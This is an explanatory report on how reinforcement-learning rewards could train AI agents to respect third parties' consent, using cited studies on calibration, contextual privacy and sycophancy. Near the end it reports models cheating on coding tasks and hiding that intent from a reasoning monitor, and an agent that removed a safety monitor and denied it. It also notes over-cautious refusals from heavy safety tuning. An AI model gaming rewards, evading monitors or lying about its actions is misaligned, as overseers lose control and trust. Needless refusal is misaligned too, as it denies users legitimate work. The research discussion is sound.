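*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules. That protects Daniel only if one of the rules is about him. The code matches none of the fault standards, because it concerns obedience to rules rather than what a model should find out. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Its separate terms for AI services require customers to obtain any legally required consents, including for other people's data. Those terms are closer to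 the permissive view because they leave consent to the user.

According to the new Model Spec, a model should not treat its prediction of what a user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. It would help if OpenAI extended this idea to third parties. In Daniel's case, a confident guess about his wishes would then not replace his answer. Simons takes the same view of cases where asking is feasible.

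Writing a rule down doesn't make a model follow it. OpenAI concedes that its current models still fall short of the Spec and is trying out other ways to train them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Several published methods could help with consent, but their experiments used factual questions, mathematics, private information and ethical dilemmas, so we can only guess how well they would work for a third party's consent.

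### Rewards that set a threshold

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the developer adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The scoring rule therefore determines which risks the agent learns to take.

If the agent scores 1 for finishing Maya's video and 0 for anything else, always posting gets the best score, because the agent loses nothing if Daniel objects. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in tests of factual knowledge. Most popular tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that admits uncertainty.

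The paper proposes an explicit confidence target, with instructions that tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For consent, the corresponding outcomes would be acting with consent, holding back and acting without consent. With a benefit of 1 and a harm of t/(1 − t), the earlier formula gives a consent threshold of t. If t is 0.9, acting without consent loses 9 points. An agent that is 95 percent sure of consent then expects to gain 0.5 points by posting. At 90 percent it expects 0, and at 80 percent it expects to lose 1 point, so it should hold back.

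Over many cases, the agent can learn which kinds of evidence usually lead to a gain, so it doesn't have to state a probability for this to work. If the developer also states t in the instructions and varies it during training, one agent could learn to use 0.5 for a birthday card and 0.9 for a voice clone.

Kalai and colleagues proposed the target mainly for scoring tests, but other researchers have trained models on similar principles. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on mathematics to withhold or flag claims when its confidence was low. On factual questions, which it had not been trained on, its confidence was about as well calibrated as that of much larger models, although it answered far fewer correctly. This is encouraging because a model that often can't predict what a third party wants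 could still learn to detect when its predictions are unreliable.

The reward works less well for the most serious acts. At a threshold of 0.999, the agent loses 999 points for one mistake. Such mistakes would be rare in training, so the agent might learn almost nothing about them, or it might stop acting altogether after a few mistakes. For intimate images, developers would do better to stop the software from running without verified permission.

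### Rewards for honest probabilities

A second kind of reward trains the agent to state how likely consent is. The usual choice is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting consent as 1 and its absence as 0. Lower scores are better. If the agent says 0.8, the score is 0.04 if Daniel consents and 0.64 if he doesn't.

Under this rule, an agent gets the best expected score by reporting its honest estimate. Suppose the true chance is 0.8. An agent that says 0.8 has an expected score of 0.16, where lower is better. One that says 0.95 has an expected score of about 0.18, and one that claims certainty has 0.2. In general, stating q when the true chance is p worsens the expected score by (q − p)².

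In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason about a question, answer it, reason about its uncertainty and then state its confidence. Its reward was the usual point for a correct answer minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. On questions that require combining facts from several articles, a model trained with the ordinary reward had an average gap of 0.37 between its confidence and its accuracy. The model trained with the new reward had a gap of 0.03 and was almost as accurate. Calibration also improved on kinds of questions not used in training, though larger errors remained there.

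A developer could train an agent to estimate consent in the same way, but thinking longer is less likely to help. A model can often find its own error in a calculation by working through it again, but it can't learn what Daniel thinks of voice clones by reasoning more about a newsletter message. The training cases would have to include chances to get better evidence, such as by asking Maya.

The Brier score also does little to stop an agent from exaggerating its estimate when it is rewarded for finishing tasks. Suppose the software posts the video whenever the agent's estimate is above 0.9, and the developer adds a small bonus for each finished task. An agent that estimates 0.85 can report 0.91 instead. This worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.0036, so a bonus of 0.01 more than offsets the loss. Developers can remove this incentive by including the 9-point penalty in the same reward,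 or by taking the estimate from a separate model whose reward doesn't depend on whether the video is posted.

### Rewards for appropriate sharing

In the experiments closest to the consent problem, researchers trained models to share some information and withhold the rest. For *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Lan, Inan and colleagues used a language model to generate roughly 700 short cases. Each case contained a task, some information about a person, a list of items the task required, and a list of items that would be inappropriate to share.

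The model reasoned about which items suited the context and then wrote its message. A program searched the message for items from the required and inappropriate lists. The reward was the share of required items included minus the share of inappropriate items included. A message with three of four required items and one of two inappropriate ones would score 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. A refusal scored 0, and so did a message that included everything, so the model could do well only by distinguishing required items from inappropriate ones.

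This training reduced inappropriate disclosure in models of several sizes while largely preserving their usefulness. It also reduced leaks by up to 40 percent on PrivacyLens, a separate benchmark in which assistants use tools and write messages. Asking the models to reason about context, without this training, also reduced leaks but made some of them less helpful. *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewarded models for correctly judging whether cases complied with European and American privacy and safety rules, and their accuracy improved.

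The reward in the study by Lan and colleagues implicitly sets how confident the model must be that an item is appropriate before including it. If the lists of required and inappropriate items are equally long, the model gains as much by including a required item as it loses by including an inappropriate one. When it is unsure about an item, it should therefore include it if it is more than 50 percent likely to be appropriate. That threshold is too low for Daniel's medical leave. Multiplying the penalty by 9 would raise it to 90 percent.

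In these cases, the lists for each task were fixed. To train agents on consent, a developer would have to make the right answer depend on what the third party wants. For example, mentioning Daniel's leave would be inappropriate in one case but required in another, where he had asked Maya to thank everyone who covered for him. Without such pairs, the agent may learn never to share health information, which is a good default but ignores what Daniel wants.

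### Training on reasons

A reward indicates which action was better but not why. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether explanations help. In experiments on older Claude models, they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though the training was about other people's choices. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped.

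Training directly on cases like those in the test was less useful. It improved the model's score on that test but not its behavior in separate audits. This suggests that a developer should not train an agent only on farewell videos and expect it to treat customers' photographs the same way. The developer could also train the agent to advise someone who is about to clone a colleague's voice, and to explain why a third person's remark is weak evidence of consent and why consent to one use doesn't cover another.

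We don't know whether such advice would make the agent itself more careful. The dilemmas tested whether a model would do something wrong when tempted. Maya's agent may instead fail because it read Daniel's message but missed that "internal newsletter" excludes a public page. Understanding why consent matters might make the agent look more carefully, but it could still need practice in reading permissions.

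Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training carried over and others did not. A developer can't assume that lessons about consent will carry over to new situations just because they come with reasons.

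### Where the right answers come from

A developer can't reward an agent for acting with consent unless someone knows whether the third party consented. User satisfaction is the easiest signal to collect in ordinary use, but it is a bad measure of third-party consent, because Maya may love a video that horrifies Daniel. In Staab and colleagues' pilot, most of the agent's privacy failures occurred when it had done what the user asked.

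Developers can instead invent cases and decide the facts themselves. This costs little, harms nobody and produces as many examples of people refusing consent as they need. As in an audit, though, the answers reflect the writers' own ideas, and invented refusals are often clearer than real ones. The agent can also be misled if the share of people who consent differs between training and real use. Suppose that half the invented people consent, and that users say "he's fine with it" three times as often when it is true as when it isn't. The agent will learn that the remark means a 75 percent chance of consent, and if it needs 90 percent to make a video, it will refuse. If nine in ten people consent in real requests, the true chance after the remark is 96 percent, and the agent will refuse to make videos it should have made. In a setting where few people consent, the same training would make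 it too willing to act.

Surveys replace the writers' guesses with answers from real people. Their main weakness is that people who volunteer to let a researcher clone their voices probably mind it less than most. Hypothetical answers, on the other hand, can overstate how much people mind. Norberg, Horne and Horne (2007), in *The Privacy Paradox*, found that people gave away more personal information than they had said they would. Disclosing your own information is different from having a colleague clone your voice, but the finding is a reason to show volunteers a finished clip instead of describing one.

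Complaints come from the people affected, but most people who object never complain. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 clones and 200 of the people don't want them. If a quarter of those 200 find out and complain, the developer receives 50 complaints. If the developer counts everyone else as willing, it records a consent rate of 95 percent, when the true rate is 80. An agent with a threshold of 90 percent would learn from these records to keep making the clones, and it would get a better Brier score on them for estimating 95 percent than for estimating 80. The error is likely to be largest for people who are afraid to complain, such as Daniel if Maya is his manager.

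Complaint records also contain nothing about the videos the agent didn't make, so they can't show whether it was too cautious. A developer could correct both errors by contacting a random sample of third parties, with the users' agreement, including some from cases where the agent didn't make the video. Even a few hundred honest answers might be more useful than a million cases in which nobody complained.

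Invented cases are good enough for written refusals, where almost everyone agrees on the answer, but volunteers are better for ambiguous messages. A complaint is good evidence that something went wrong, but the developer should never treat the lack of one as consent.

### Agents that ask about everything

If training doesn't penalize questions, an agent can avoid every penalty by asking, and it will ask about low-risk requests such as birthday cards as well as high-risk ones such as voice clones. Simulated users make this worse because they answer immediately and never get annoyed.

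The obvious remedy is to reduce the agent's reward slightly for each question it asks. With a threshold of 0.9 and a deduction of 0.05, the agent does best to stop asking once it is more than about 99.4 percent sure. The deduction should be larger when the question reveals a secret or goes to someone who has already answered. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave agents vague requests for software and research work and penalized questions that a simulated user would find hard to answer. The agents learned to ask better questions. Nobody has shown that this kind of penalty works when the third party has most of the relevant information and the user is the one interrupted.

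Agents can also become too quick to refuse. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that adding a few hundred safety examples to a model's training data made it much safer. With too many, the model began to refuse harmless requests that looked like dangerous ones. Training on consent should therefore include many cases where the third party has clearly agreed, and should penalize the agent for refusing in those cases.

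### Agents that trust any claim of consent

If every invented user in training tells the truth, "he's fine with it" always means that the other person consents, so the agent learns to act whenever it sees the phrase.

One way to reduce flattery in language models is to train them on claims that are true or false regardless of the user's stated opinion. Wei, Huang and colleagues did this in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), and their models became less likely to repeat a user's opinion on new questions.

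Copying that method exactly would be a mistake for consent. If the invented users' claims had no connection with the truth, the agent would learn to ignore Maya completely, even though she knows something about Daniel. The invented users should be wrong about as often as real ones, and their error rates should differ as they do in real life between hurried and unhurried users and between bare assurances and detailed accounts. Developers would need data from real requests to set these rates, and would have to update them as users learned which details persuade the agent.

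### Agents that stop recording doubts

If a developer punishes an agent for recording a doubt in its written reasoning and then acting, the agent may learn to stop recording doubts.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks and described the cheating in its reasoning. When they penalized such descriptions heavily, the model learned to hide its intentions and still cheated. They recommend not training directly on the reasoning, even though this means accepting some bad behaviour that the penalty might have prevented.

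For consent, the developer should score what the agent did to Daniel and leave its written doubts out of the reward. This removes the direct pressure to write less, though an agent might still do so for other reasons, such as a limit on the length of its reasoning.

Another remedy is to reward honest reports separately. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues had a model write a confession after its answer, describing any instructions it had failed to follow. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, and admitting a fault did not lower the reward for the answer. On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke a rule without confessing in 4.4 percent of cases on average.

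The method could make it easier to tell negligence from recklessness in an audit, but it is less useful to Daniel because the confession comes after the video is up. An agent can also confess only to faults it recognizes, so an agent that never thought about Daniel's consent may sincerely report that it followed every instruction. An agent could still lie, too. Constantin mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

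### Caution that holds only in familiar cases

An agent may learn to check consent only for the kinds of tasks it trained on. If all its training cases mention photographs or voices, it may check carefully before cloning Daniel's voice but then write a public post in his name without asking whether he agreed.

More varied training cases should help, but only if they include conflicting considerations. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the new Model Spec's examples because several considerations support the same answer. Such examples don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict. An agent trained only on strangers requesting nude images could learn to avoid nudity and learn nothing about consent. Matched cases like those in the audit, where only the third party's message changes, would teach it more about consent.

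The best evidence for a remedy comes from studies by Lan and colleagues and by Kutasov and colleagues, in which training on invented cases and on advice to others improved behaviour on tests of a different kind. To find out whether training on consent transfers in the same way, a developer could leave one type of act out of the training data. For example, it might train the agent on photographs, emails and medical details, then test it on cloned voices.

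If the agent failed that test, adding examples of voice cloning to the training data would probably fix the failure, but the developer would still know little about how the agent would handle the next type of act the developer hadn't thought of. This is another reason to build the speaker's confirmation into the voice software, so that Daniel's protection doesn't depend on what the agent has learned.
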